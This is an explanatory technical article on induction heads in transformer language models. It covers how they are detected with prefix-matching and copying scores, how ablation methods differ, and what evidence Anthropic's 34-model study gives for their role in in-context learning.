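# Induction heads in large pretrained language models: how they are detected and what they do

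## The induction circuit and the terms needed to study it

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated text. When the current word appeared earlier in a passage, the head finds the word that followed it and makes that word a more likely prediction. In a story about Mrs Dursley, the head makes "Dursley" more likely each time "Mrs" comes up again. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic worked out the mechanism from the parameters of a two-layer model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then found heads with the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and argued that they may account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its context. It is harder to determine whether the heads in large models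 also use the mechanism found in the two-layer model.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between input and output the model keeps one running vector for each position, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector that stands for the token. Every later component reads from it and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, with normalisation left out, as

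$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

where $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Since each step only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every component along the way. That is why researchers can ask what one component contributed, and why they can take its contribution out again.

The MLP is the layer's feed-forward block, and it processes each position separately. Moving information between positions falls to the attention heads. A head at position $i$ compares its own vector $x_i$ with the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including $i$, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and collects information in proportion to those weights:

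$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query, $W_K x_j$ is the key, and $d$ is their dimension. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two can be studied separately, because with the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

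People also use "circuit" more broadly, for any group of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The induction circuit is a circuit in this sense.

### The circuit in a two-layer model

If we treat each word as one token, a model given the text "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs" should predict "Dursley" next. Elhage and colleagues studied models with attention heads but no MLPs, typically with 12 heads in each layer.

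In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At "Dursley" it attends to "Mrs", and its OV circuit adds information to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by Mrs". The head can write this into directions of the residual stream vector that the token's own identity does not use, so later components can still read "Dursley" there. The same head writes "preceded by Dursley" at "smiled", and so on through the text.

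In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Mrs" forms a query from the token "Mrs". Its keys come from the "preceded by" information, so the query matches "Dursley" rather than the earlier "Mrs". If the match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the attention weight on "Dursley" is $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97%. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head feeds the key of another.

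The OV circuit then reads the token identity at "Dursley" and adds a vector at the final position that raises the logit of "Dursley". So the head chooses a position based on the token before it, then copies the token at that position. If the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads in these models attend to a special marker at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

One layer is not enough because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved, and in the first layer the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about the "Mrs" before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information so that a later head can match on it.

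One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on which tokens tended to follow which in the training data. An induction head does not need these statistics about the particular pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where no token has a usual successor, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

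Real text is less tidy than the example, partly because tokenizers often split names into pieces. Completing a name can therefore take several rounds of the same operation. In the two-layer model studied in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a candidate induction head attends to an earlier "ley", the last piece of "Dursley".

The actual circuit is also somewhat messier than the simple account. Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had affected their diagram of which heads feed into which. In the corrected version, the induction heads still draw on the previous-token head, but two of them also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well the simple account fits in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He used Redwood's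 own two-layer models, which are about the easiest setting for such a test. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and checked how much of the head's effect on the loss survived. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which still left out roughly a quarter of the head's effect.

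### Defining the head by its weights or by its behaviour

Under the weight-based definition, a head is an induction head if its parameters implement the circuit just described. Elhage and colleagues tested for this using eigenvalues. The full OV circuit maps input tokens to output logits, and each of its eigenvectors is a weighted mix of tokens that the circuit multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that the tokens in the mix raise their own logits, which is copying. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Elhage and colleagues applied the same test to the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head, where positive eigenvalues mean that a current token X matches positions preceded by X. The induction heads in their model were all at the extreme positive end in both tests. They did not treat this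 as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

The behavioural definition identifies an induction head by what it does rather than by its parameters. Olsson and colleagues show a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and raises that token's logit. Random tokens don't help a head that merely copies plausible successors. Heads meet these criteria to varying degrees, so any count of induction heads needs a score and a cutoff.

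Work on large models uses the behavioural definition mostly because these models contain MLPs. In an attention-only model, one can multiply matrices together to follow a path from input token to attention score. An MLP adds a nonlinear function to the path, so matrix multiplication alone can no longer describe it. Large models also have far more pairs of heads to check. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, compared with 144 in a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer. A behavioural test needs only a few forward passes.

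However, the test does not show how a head finds its target. Olsson and colleagues report signs that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has induction heads that work by a different route, through token positions. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) note in a footnote to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification, and they call theirs "behavioural induction heads". They select heads using only the attention half of the definition, without a copying test. In the literature on large models, "induction head" nearly always means a head identified by its behaviour in a similar way.

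### Two measures called in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of the text in its context to improve its predictions, without any change to its parameters. Researchers measure it in two ways, and results from one measure do not necessarily hold for the other.

The token-loss difference compares a model's average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. Olsson and colleagues average it over many texts at each position. If the average loss is 2.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at the 50th token and 2.4 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats. This corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 6% at the 50th position and about 9% at the 500th. The paper writes the subtraction in both orders, but 50th minus 500th is more convenient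 because a larger number then means more use of context.

Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it requires no choice of task. It also counts everything that makes later text easier to predict, from a repeated surname to a recognisable subject. Because the score is a difference between two losses, damaging the model can increase it. If an intervention raises the losses to 3.2 and 2.6, the model is worse at both positions, yet its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw something like this when they removed heads other than induction heads from small attention-only models.

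Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a task presented only through examples in its prompt. In one task from Crosbie and Shutova, strings that alternate two letters, such as X H X H, are labelled "Foo", and random strings, such as Z E W F, are labelled "Bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn their use from the prompt. The prompt lists some labelled strings and ends with a new one, and the answer counts as correct if the model gives the right label a higher probability than the other. Llama-3-8B got 67.3% with five examples and 91.3% with ten, compared with 50% for guessing.

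A head that copies surnames would contribute to the token-loss difference but might not help at all with the alternating letters. This difference is easy to miss because papers on both measures use the term "in-context learning".

### Ways of removing a head

To find out how a head affects either measure, researchers remove all or part of its contribution and run the model again. The removal methods differ in what they leave in place, and these differences can change the conclusions.

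Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. All other components keep their parameters, but later ones recompute their outputs from a residual stream that lacks the head's contribution. One drawback is that zero may be far from anything the head normally outputs, so later components can behave abnormally because their input is unusual, even apart from the loss of the head's information.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over some body of text. This keeps what the head contributes regardless of the input and removes what depends on the particular prompt. Crosbie and Shutova computed their averages over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, built from a dataset of varied written and spoken English. The choice of text matters because an average over prompts that all share one template would keep the template's information.

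Zero and mean ablation can give different results. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post, examines which attention head drove a feature (a learned direction in the model's activations) that responded to induction sequences. Zero-ablating one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, while zero-ablating the head that mattered most for accuracy on the task cut it by only 12%. Mean ablation pointed to a different head. This result covers one feature in one model, but it is a good reason to check which method each paper used before comparing their numbers.

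Pattern-preserving ablation also removes the head's output, but it holds the attention weights of all later heads at their values in the intact model. Olsson and colleagues use it for their main results. In the Dursley example, zero-ablating the previous-token head means the induction head no longer attends to "Dursley", so the prediction gets worse. With pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head still attends to "Dursley" and copies it, so the previous-token head looks nearly irrelevant. The method therefore measures the content a head passes on, but not its effect on where later heads attend.

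Attention knockout is the narrowest of these interventions. It blocks a head from attending to chosen positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The OV circuit is unchanged, and the weights on the remaining positions grow so that they still sum to one. In the example, blocking "Dursley" would leave the induction head with four positions of equal score, each with a weight of 25%. Crosbie and Shutova use knockout to stop each token from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to it. If this hurts the model about as much as ablating the whole head does, the head probably contributes to the task mostly through the induction pattern.

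## The repeated-random-token test

The behavioural test for induction heads uses a repeated sequence of random tokens, such as "lamp fork tide oak lamp fork tide oak". In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" after a second "Mrs" only because "Dursley" looks like a surname. In the random sequence, "fork" is not a likely word after "lamp", so a head that attends to "fork" after the second "lamp" is probably responding to the repetition.

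No model can do much better than guess on the first copy. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and if all are equally likely, the lowest achievable average loss is about 11 nats per token. The loss on the second copy can fall almost to zero, but only if the model uses the first copy.

### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. For $N$ random tokens shown twice, with $A_{ij}$ again the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, it is

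$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

The earlier copy of the token at position $i$ is at $i-N$, and the target is one step later, at $i-N+1$. A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention on the target throughout the second copy. The sum leaves out the final token, because its target is the start of the second copy rather than a token in the first.

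With four tokens shown twice, the sum has three terms. The attention values below are invented.

| Current token | Target | Induction head | Previous-token head | Same-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second "lamp" | first "fork" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| second "fork" | first "tide" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| second "tide" | first "oak" | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| **Score** | | **0.80** | **0.02** | **0.03** |

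The previous-token head scores near zero because, at the second "fork", it attends to the preceding "lamp" rather than to "tide" in the first copy. The same-token head attends from the second "fork" to the first "fork", one position before the target.

Four tokens are too few for a real test, because a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.17. With 50 tokens shown twice, it would score about 0.014.

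### The copying score

A head can attend to the right token and still not make it more likely, so Olsson and colleagues score copying separately. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on each token's logit and ignores anything later layers do with its output.
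3. Subtract the mean effect, since raising every logit equally changes no probabilities, and set negative values to zero.
4. Compare the increase for the attended token with the increase for all the tokens in the sample, as a ratio.
5. Rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1, and average over ten samples.

According to their appendix, the ratio is 0 when the head raises only other tokens and 0.5 when it raises only the attended one. A plain share would go up to 1. The appendix gives no formula, but one that fits the stated range counts the attended token twice in the denominator:

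$$\rho = \frac{r_a}{r_a + \sum_k r_k}, \qquad \text{copying score} = 4\rho - 1$$

Here $r_k$ is the increase for token $k$ after step 3, the sum runs over the sample, and $a$ is the attended token. If a head raises the attended token by 6 and the others by a total of 2, then $\rho = 6/(6+2) = 0.75$ and the copying score is 0.5. If the head lowers the attended token relative to the average, $r_a$ is zero and the score is −1, however small the reduction.

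### Checking the scores against the weights

Both scores measure behaviour. To check whether they also reflect the mechanism behind it, Olsson and colleagues compared them with measures computed from the weights of small attention-only models.

The copying score uses the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, as in the earlier work on the two-layer model. It is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative.

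For prefix matching, they needed to follow the path from a token, through a previous-token head, to the key of the head under test. For a head $h$ and an earlier head $k$, the matrix for this path is

$$W^{(k)} = W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{k}\, W_E$$

where $W_E$ holds the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, and $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the QK and OV circuits. The entry in row X and column Y is this path's contribution to the attention score when the current token is X and head $k$ has copied Y into the position under comparison. If $k$ is a previous-token head, that position comes right after Y. An induction head should therefore have large entries on the diagonal, where X and Y are the same token.

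Most earlier heads are not previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore measured $p_k$, head $k$'s average attention to the preceding token on a sample text, and used it to weight the matrices before adding them up:

$$\text{trace score} = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\sum_k p_k W^{(k)}\Big)$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues. With a vocabulary of two tokens and diagonal entries of 4 and 3, the trace is 7 and both tokens match. Entries of 9 and −2 also give 7, but the path would steer the head away from the right position for the second token. A large trace therefore shows that tokens match on average, but not that every token does.

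Olsson and colleagues report that each behavioural score correlates well with its weight-based counterpart in the small attention-only models. They show this in plots but give no correlation coefficient, so readers can't easily tell how many heads the two methods would classify differently. The trace also covers only the simplest path, in which the query comes straight from the current token's starting vector and the key passes through one earlier head. In a deep model with MLPs, a head could match prefixes through another path and still have a small trace. The check is good evidence for the behavioural test in models whose weights researchers can already read, but applying it to large models requires assuming that the two methods still agree there.

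### Differences between protocols

Later researchers kept the basic test but changed most of its settings. Crosbie and Shutova used 50 tokens and left out the most common and least common 4% of the vocabulary. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) followed the same procedure with more sequences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) showed 50 tokens only twice but averaged over many more samples. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also used 50 tokens and two copies. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used the longest sequence, with 1,000 common tokens.

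| Work | Tokens | Copies | Samples | Distance back to nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | 5 | 49 |
| Pouw and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 25 | 49 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 49 |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | 2 | not given | 49 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | not given | 999 |

Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token before the repeated text because, without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real data scored unusually low. They mistakenly left this token out of the copying test.

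With four copies, a token in the last copy has three correct targets, and the papers differ in how clearly they explain how to score attention to them. Olsson and colleagues describe an average over all attention entries that point to a target. Taken literally, this limits the score to about 0.5, because each token has six such entries across the last three copies, while the total attention from its three occurrences there is only three. Crosbie and Shutova describe the calculation similarly but report scores of up to 0.98, so they presumably added up the attention to all of a token's targets before averaging. Pouw and colleagues say explicitly that they divide by the number of tokens. The appendix by Olsson and colleagues also describes the targets as tokens that "preceded" the earlier copies, which is almost certainly a slip for "followed".

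Sequence length also affects the score, because attention weights sum to one. The idealised head in the Dursley example put 97% of its attention on the match when there were five positions. With the same pre-softmax scores, it would put 67% there with 75 positions, which is about the middle of the second copy of a 50-token sequence, and 9% with 1,500 positions. Real heads can be much sharper, but a longer sequence should, if anything, lower their scores.

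The published scores show the opposite. Bajaj and colleagues, who used the longest sequence, report a mean score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more. Even if all of those heads scored 1 and every other head scored just under 0.3, the mean would be about 0.32, and the actual mean is probably far lower. The difference between two such similar models is unlikely to explain the gap, so one of the calculations probably differs from its published description. Comparing heads within a paper therefore seems safer than comparing scores across papers.

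### Where to put the cut-off

Crosbie and Shutova treat a score of 0.3 as a sign of some specialisation, but for their ablations they select the top 1% and the top 3% of heads. Yin and Steinhardt select the top 2%.

Li and colleagues use a rule that adapts to the scores. They sort the heads from highest to lowest score, plot score against rank, and draw a straight line from the first point to the last. The elbow is the rank at which the curve is farthest from this line, which is roughly where the steep part ends. They search for it only among the top 20% of heads, and then keep the $K$ highest-scoring heads, where

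$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\, K_{0.3}\big)$$

Here $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and above 0.3. The rule cuts at the elbow, but always keeps heads that score above 0.3 and removes any that score 0.1 or less.

Suppose a model has 100 heads. The top eight score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.12, and the other 92 decline evenly from 0.05 to 0. The elbow is at rank 9, eight heads score above 0.1, and five score above 0.3, so $K = \max(\min(9, 8), 5) = 8$.

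| Cut-off | Induction heads counted |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 |
| Top 2% | 2 |
| Top 3% | 3 |
| Score of at least 0.3 | 5 |
| Elbow rule | 8 |

The choice of cut-off can make just as large a difference in practice. Li and colleagues used the elbow rule on fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and found 24 to 26 induction heads. Keeping only the top 2% of heads would leave about three.

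A percentage cutoff is convenient for ablations because it fixes how many heads to remove. We can't use it to count a model's induction heads, since it selects the same number whether no heads match prefixes or half of them do. A fixed score cutoff allows a count, but changing the sequence length may move heads across it. The elbow rule depends less on any single threshold, although its limits of 0.1 and 0.3 are still arbitrary.

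### What a high score leaves open

The scores have no natural cut-off. Olsson and colleagues note that their measurements form a continuum, though some heads clearly match and copy far more than chance would explain. They also found a sharper distribution of scores in their small models than in their full-size ones. The line between induction heads and other heads is therefore less clear in larger models, where researchers depend most on the test.

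Most later work does not test whether the heads it identifies copy. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that followed the current one last time, but fail to promote it or even make it less likely. They are not induction heads by Olsson and colleagues' definition, but a search based on attention alone would include them. Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching is enough, because high scores pick out induction heads specifically, while less relevant heads often copy too. That is a good reason not to select heads by copying alone, but selecting by prefix matching alone can still include heads that suppress the right token. The problem is probably small, since Olsson and colleagues found that the two scores agree best among the strongest prefix matchers.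 Still, an ablation that removes a few suppressing heads along with the copying ones could make the copying heads look less important than they are.

Another weakness of the usual protocols is that the nearest target is always the same distance back, for example 49 positions with a 50-token sequence. A head that always attended exactly 49 positions back would get a perfect score without matching any tokens. Such a head may be unlikely, and researchers could rule it out by repeating the test with sequences of different lengths.

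The test also shows only what a head does with exact repeats. On other text, the same head may do something else or several things at once. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task shown in the prompt. The top 2% of heads by each measure did not overlap in seven of their twelve models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But in most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of prefix-matching scores, which is roughly rank 50 to 100 in a model with 1,024 heads. A cut-off at the top 2% would exclude most of them, but a cut-off at the top 100 heads could include many, and an ablation would then remove both kinds.

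The test would be less reliable if heads ranked differently on random and meaningful text. Pouw and colleagues compared the two in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers trained further on a mixture of text and speech, with the speech converted into tokens. They first scored the heads on repeated random tokens, using text, speech, or both interleaved. Then they scored them on 120 ordinary prompts for a text-to-speech task, in which written sentences alternate with spoken versions. Whenever a token in a prompt had occurred before, they measured the attention from it to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. For comparison, they also measured its attention to a randomly chosen earlier token.

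Both methods gave similar distributions of scores across heads, and Pouw and colleagues conclude that heads that match prefixes strongly on random text behave similarly on well-formed input. This supports the random-token test, but the comparison covers one model and relies on plots of the scores rather than a correlation. The prompts were also fairly uniform, with short sentences such as "the boy judged the adult", synthesised speech and a fixed layout. Even on these prompts, the ranking of heads depended partly on whether the tokens were text or speech, and only 25 heads were in the top 50 for both.

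## Anthropic's 34 models, up to 13 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues had shown how a two-layer model repeats "Mrs Dursley", but not whether larger models do the same or how much they gain from it. Olsson and colleagues studied both questions in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They suspected that induction heads in large models do more than copy. A head that matches tokens by meaning could find an earlier passage that only resembles the current one, and promote a continuation similar to the earlier one. Translation could work this way if the earlier passage is the same sentence in another language. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads of this kind might account for most of the token-loss difference in models of every size.

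Anthropic's researchers couldn't trace the mechanism through the weights of models with MLPs, so they looked for indirect evidence. They recorded when induction heads appeared during training, changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, removed heads from small models, and examined individual heads in the largest one.

### Models and checkpoints

The main comparison covers three series of six models each.

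| Series | Layers | Heads per layer | Training tokens | Checkpoints per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 | 12 | 10 billion | 200 |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 | 12 | 10 billion | 200 |
| Full-scale, with MLPs | 4 to 40 | 8 to 48 | 400 billion | 14 or 15 |

The other 16 models are those for the architecture experiment and small ones that Olsson and colleagues trained only on books. The full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic had already used them in other work, including *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which also covers a 52-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues left out.

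Each model was trained only once, and all models trained on the same dataset received the same text in the same order. At each checkpoint, Olsson and colleagues scored the heads and measured the loss at every position in the same 10,000 texts, each 512 tokens long.

Anthropic also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time and repeating this throughout training, but only in small models. The six small attention-only models have 252 heads in total, so removing each head once at each of 200 checkpoints takes 50,400 runs.

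Running the same ablations on the full-scale models would have taken much more compute. The largest has 1,600 heads and the smallest has 32, so the largest needs 50 times as many ablations. Each one takes about 1,000 times as much compute, which makes the full set about 50,000 times as much. A footnote in the paper gives a growth rate that would put the figure nearer 10,000, but that rate seems to be based on the number of heads in one layer rather than in the whole model.

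### The change early in training

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and it stays there for the rest of training. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token at the 500th position therefore rises from less than 1.17 times that at the 50th position to about 1.5 times.

Some heads develop high prefix-matching scores in the same window. One-layer models, however, never form induction heads, and their token-loss difference stays small. Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

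The phase change is large enough to appear as a bump in the overall loss curve. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but here the fall speeds up again for a while. Since the curve averages over a huge number of tokens, learning a skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it. The bump suggests that the model improves on something that comes up constantly in ordinary text.

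Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions at the start and end of the phase change, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involve repeated tokens. The model becomes much better at predicting "leys", the last piece of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It becomes worse at predicting "Potter" the first time the text mentions "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce both the improvement and the mistake. This is only one passage, but the mistake is useful evidence because a general improvement in the model's knowledge of English wouldn't explain it.

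Other pairs of token positions show the same pattern as the 50th and 500th. This is because the loss mostly stops falling after about the 50th token of a text before the phase change, whereas after the phase change it keeps falling well beyond that point.

More strangely, the token-loss difference ends up at about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, from two layers to 40. The larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it lowers both losses in the subtraction by about the same amount and cancels out. The token-loss difference therefore won't show whether a 13-billion-parameter model makes much better use of the first few words of a text than a two-layer model does.

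### What the timing leaves open

Two sharp changes that coincide in dozens of models are probably connected, but their timing is known much less precisely in the large models. The small models have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, which puts about 50 checkpoints in a window of 2.5 billion tokens. In the full-scale models, the number of training steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next. Where the batch size stayed constant, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. With checkpoints this far apart, we can tell that induction heads and the higher token-loss difference both appeared between two of them, but not which came first.

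Olsson and colleagues say that no scheduled change in the training settings seems to coincide with the transition. In their small models, however, the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change at roughly 1 to 3 billion. This warm-up is unlikely to be the whole cause, because one-layer models went through it without a phase change. The small models trained only on books also went through the transition, so it doesn't depend on one particular dataset.

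A common cause is harder to rule out. An induction head needs information that an earlier head has written to the residual stream. If the phase change is the point at which a model learns to pass information between layers in general, many other mechanisms could form at the same time. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that formed, and the one researchers had a test for.

After the phase change, the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token and its loss at the 500th stays at 0.4 nats, but both losses keep falling as training continues. New mechanisms could be responsible for some of that later improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore think their argument is better supported at the time of the phase change than at the end of training. Over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change, but they call it naive to treat that as the share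 due to induction heads.

According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it is still unclear when and why induction heads form during training on natural language.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Instead of leaving it to a previous-token head to mark "Dursley" as preceded by "Mrs", they mixed each key with the key at the previous position:

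$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, and the function $\sigma$ converts it into a weight between 0 and 1. Olsson and colleagues call the resulting key a smeared key. The first token in the text keeps its ordinary key.

If a head has learned a weight of 0.1, then in the text "Then Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs", the key at "Dursley" is 90% the key for "Mrs". If the query at the final "Mrs" scores 5 against the ordinary key for "Mrs" and 0 against every other key, it scores 4.5 at "Dursley", 0.5 at each "Mrs" and 0 elsewhere. After the softmax, "Dursley" gets about 93% of the attention. The information that the head copies is unmixed, so it still raises the logit of "Dursley", and one head does what would otherwise take two.

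If induction heads are the main source of the token-loss difference, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If the heads are only one of several large sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, along with standard models of both depths. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change, which the standard one-layer model never does, and the two-layer smeared-key model did so earlier than the standard two-layer model.

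Later work supports the premise that one standard layer isn't enough. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a similar design, which can mix in the previous position's value (the vector that the OV circuit reads) as well as its key. One layer of it learned to continue repeated sequences perfectly, while a standard one-layer model did poorly. The design didn't help with memorising fixed three-token sequences, so it doesn't seem to improve learning in general.

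Xu and colleagues also trained language models of up to 19 billion parameters with this design and report better performance or faster training. Easier access to the previous token therefore plausibly helps at scale, but these results don't show that induction heads are the reason.

The same problem applies to the original experiment. Smeared keys help any head that benefits from knowing which token came before. For example, a head could find surnames by attending to whatever follows "Mr" or "Mrs", without matching the current token. Such heads might account for some of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in the token-loss difference, and that larger models may use other mechanisms too.

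### Removing heads from the small models

Ablations in the small models give the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed each head in turn, using pattern-preserving ablation, and remeasured the token-loss difference. In the small attention-only models, induction heads appear to account for almost all of this difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

They also tested whether removing a head reverses the phase change. For each model, they recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the transition, and scaled this list of changes to a vector of length one. They then took the dot product of this vector with the changes in loss caused by removing a head. A negative result means removing the head pushes the losses back towards where they were before the transition.

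As an example with invented numbers, suppose the scaled vector is −0.8 for "leys", which became easier to predict, and 0.6 for "Potter", which became harder. If removing a head raises the loss on "leys" by 0.4 and lowers it on "Potter" by 0.3, the dot product is $(-0.8)(0.4) + (0.6)(-0.3) = -0.5$. The induction heads in the small models generally had negative values too.

There is good reason to trust such ablations in an attention-only model, because any use of earlier text has to come through the heads. Apart from normalisation, the logits are a sum of the heads' contributions and one that depends only on the current token. MLPs make the results harder to interpret, partly because the unusual input after an ablation can disrupt them. An MLP may also use two heads but work well enough with either, in which case removing one at a time would understate the importance of both.

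Olsson and colleagues also found exceptions they couldn't explain. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that is not an induction head has much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changes the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

Other researchers have since removed induction heads from larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With all their induction heads removed, the two smaller models predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is strong evidence that the models rely on induction heads for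 that task, but we can't infer from it what share of the token-loss difference on ordinary text comes from those heads.

### Where the heads are

In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the small models with MLPs and five or six layers, they are more often in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most are in the first half of the layers. Olsson and colleagues' plots highlight a sample of 100 heads per model, weighted towards high prefix-matching scores, so they show the general pattern more clearly than the exact proportions.

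A head's depth affects what its output can do. In a two-layer model, the induction head writes to the residual stream just before the model computes its logits, so it can do little except promote particular tokens. In the 40-layer model, at least 20 more layers follow most of the induction heads. Heads and MLPs in those layers can use the induction heads' output in further computation, which the copying score would miss.

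Induction heads may not be in the early layers of every model. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, an open model family, and found candidate heads mostly from the middle layers onwards.

### Three heads in the 40-layer model

Olsson and colleagues then looked in their largest model for heads that pass the repeated-random-token test but also do something more abstract. They describe three in detail, one of which mainly copies.

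| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

All three prefix-matching scores are above 0.5, so Olsson and colleagues probably calculated them the way Crosbie and Shutova seem to have, rather than the way described in the Olsson paper's appendix.

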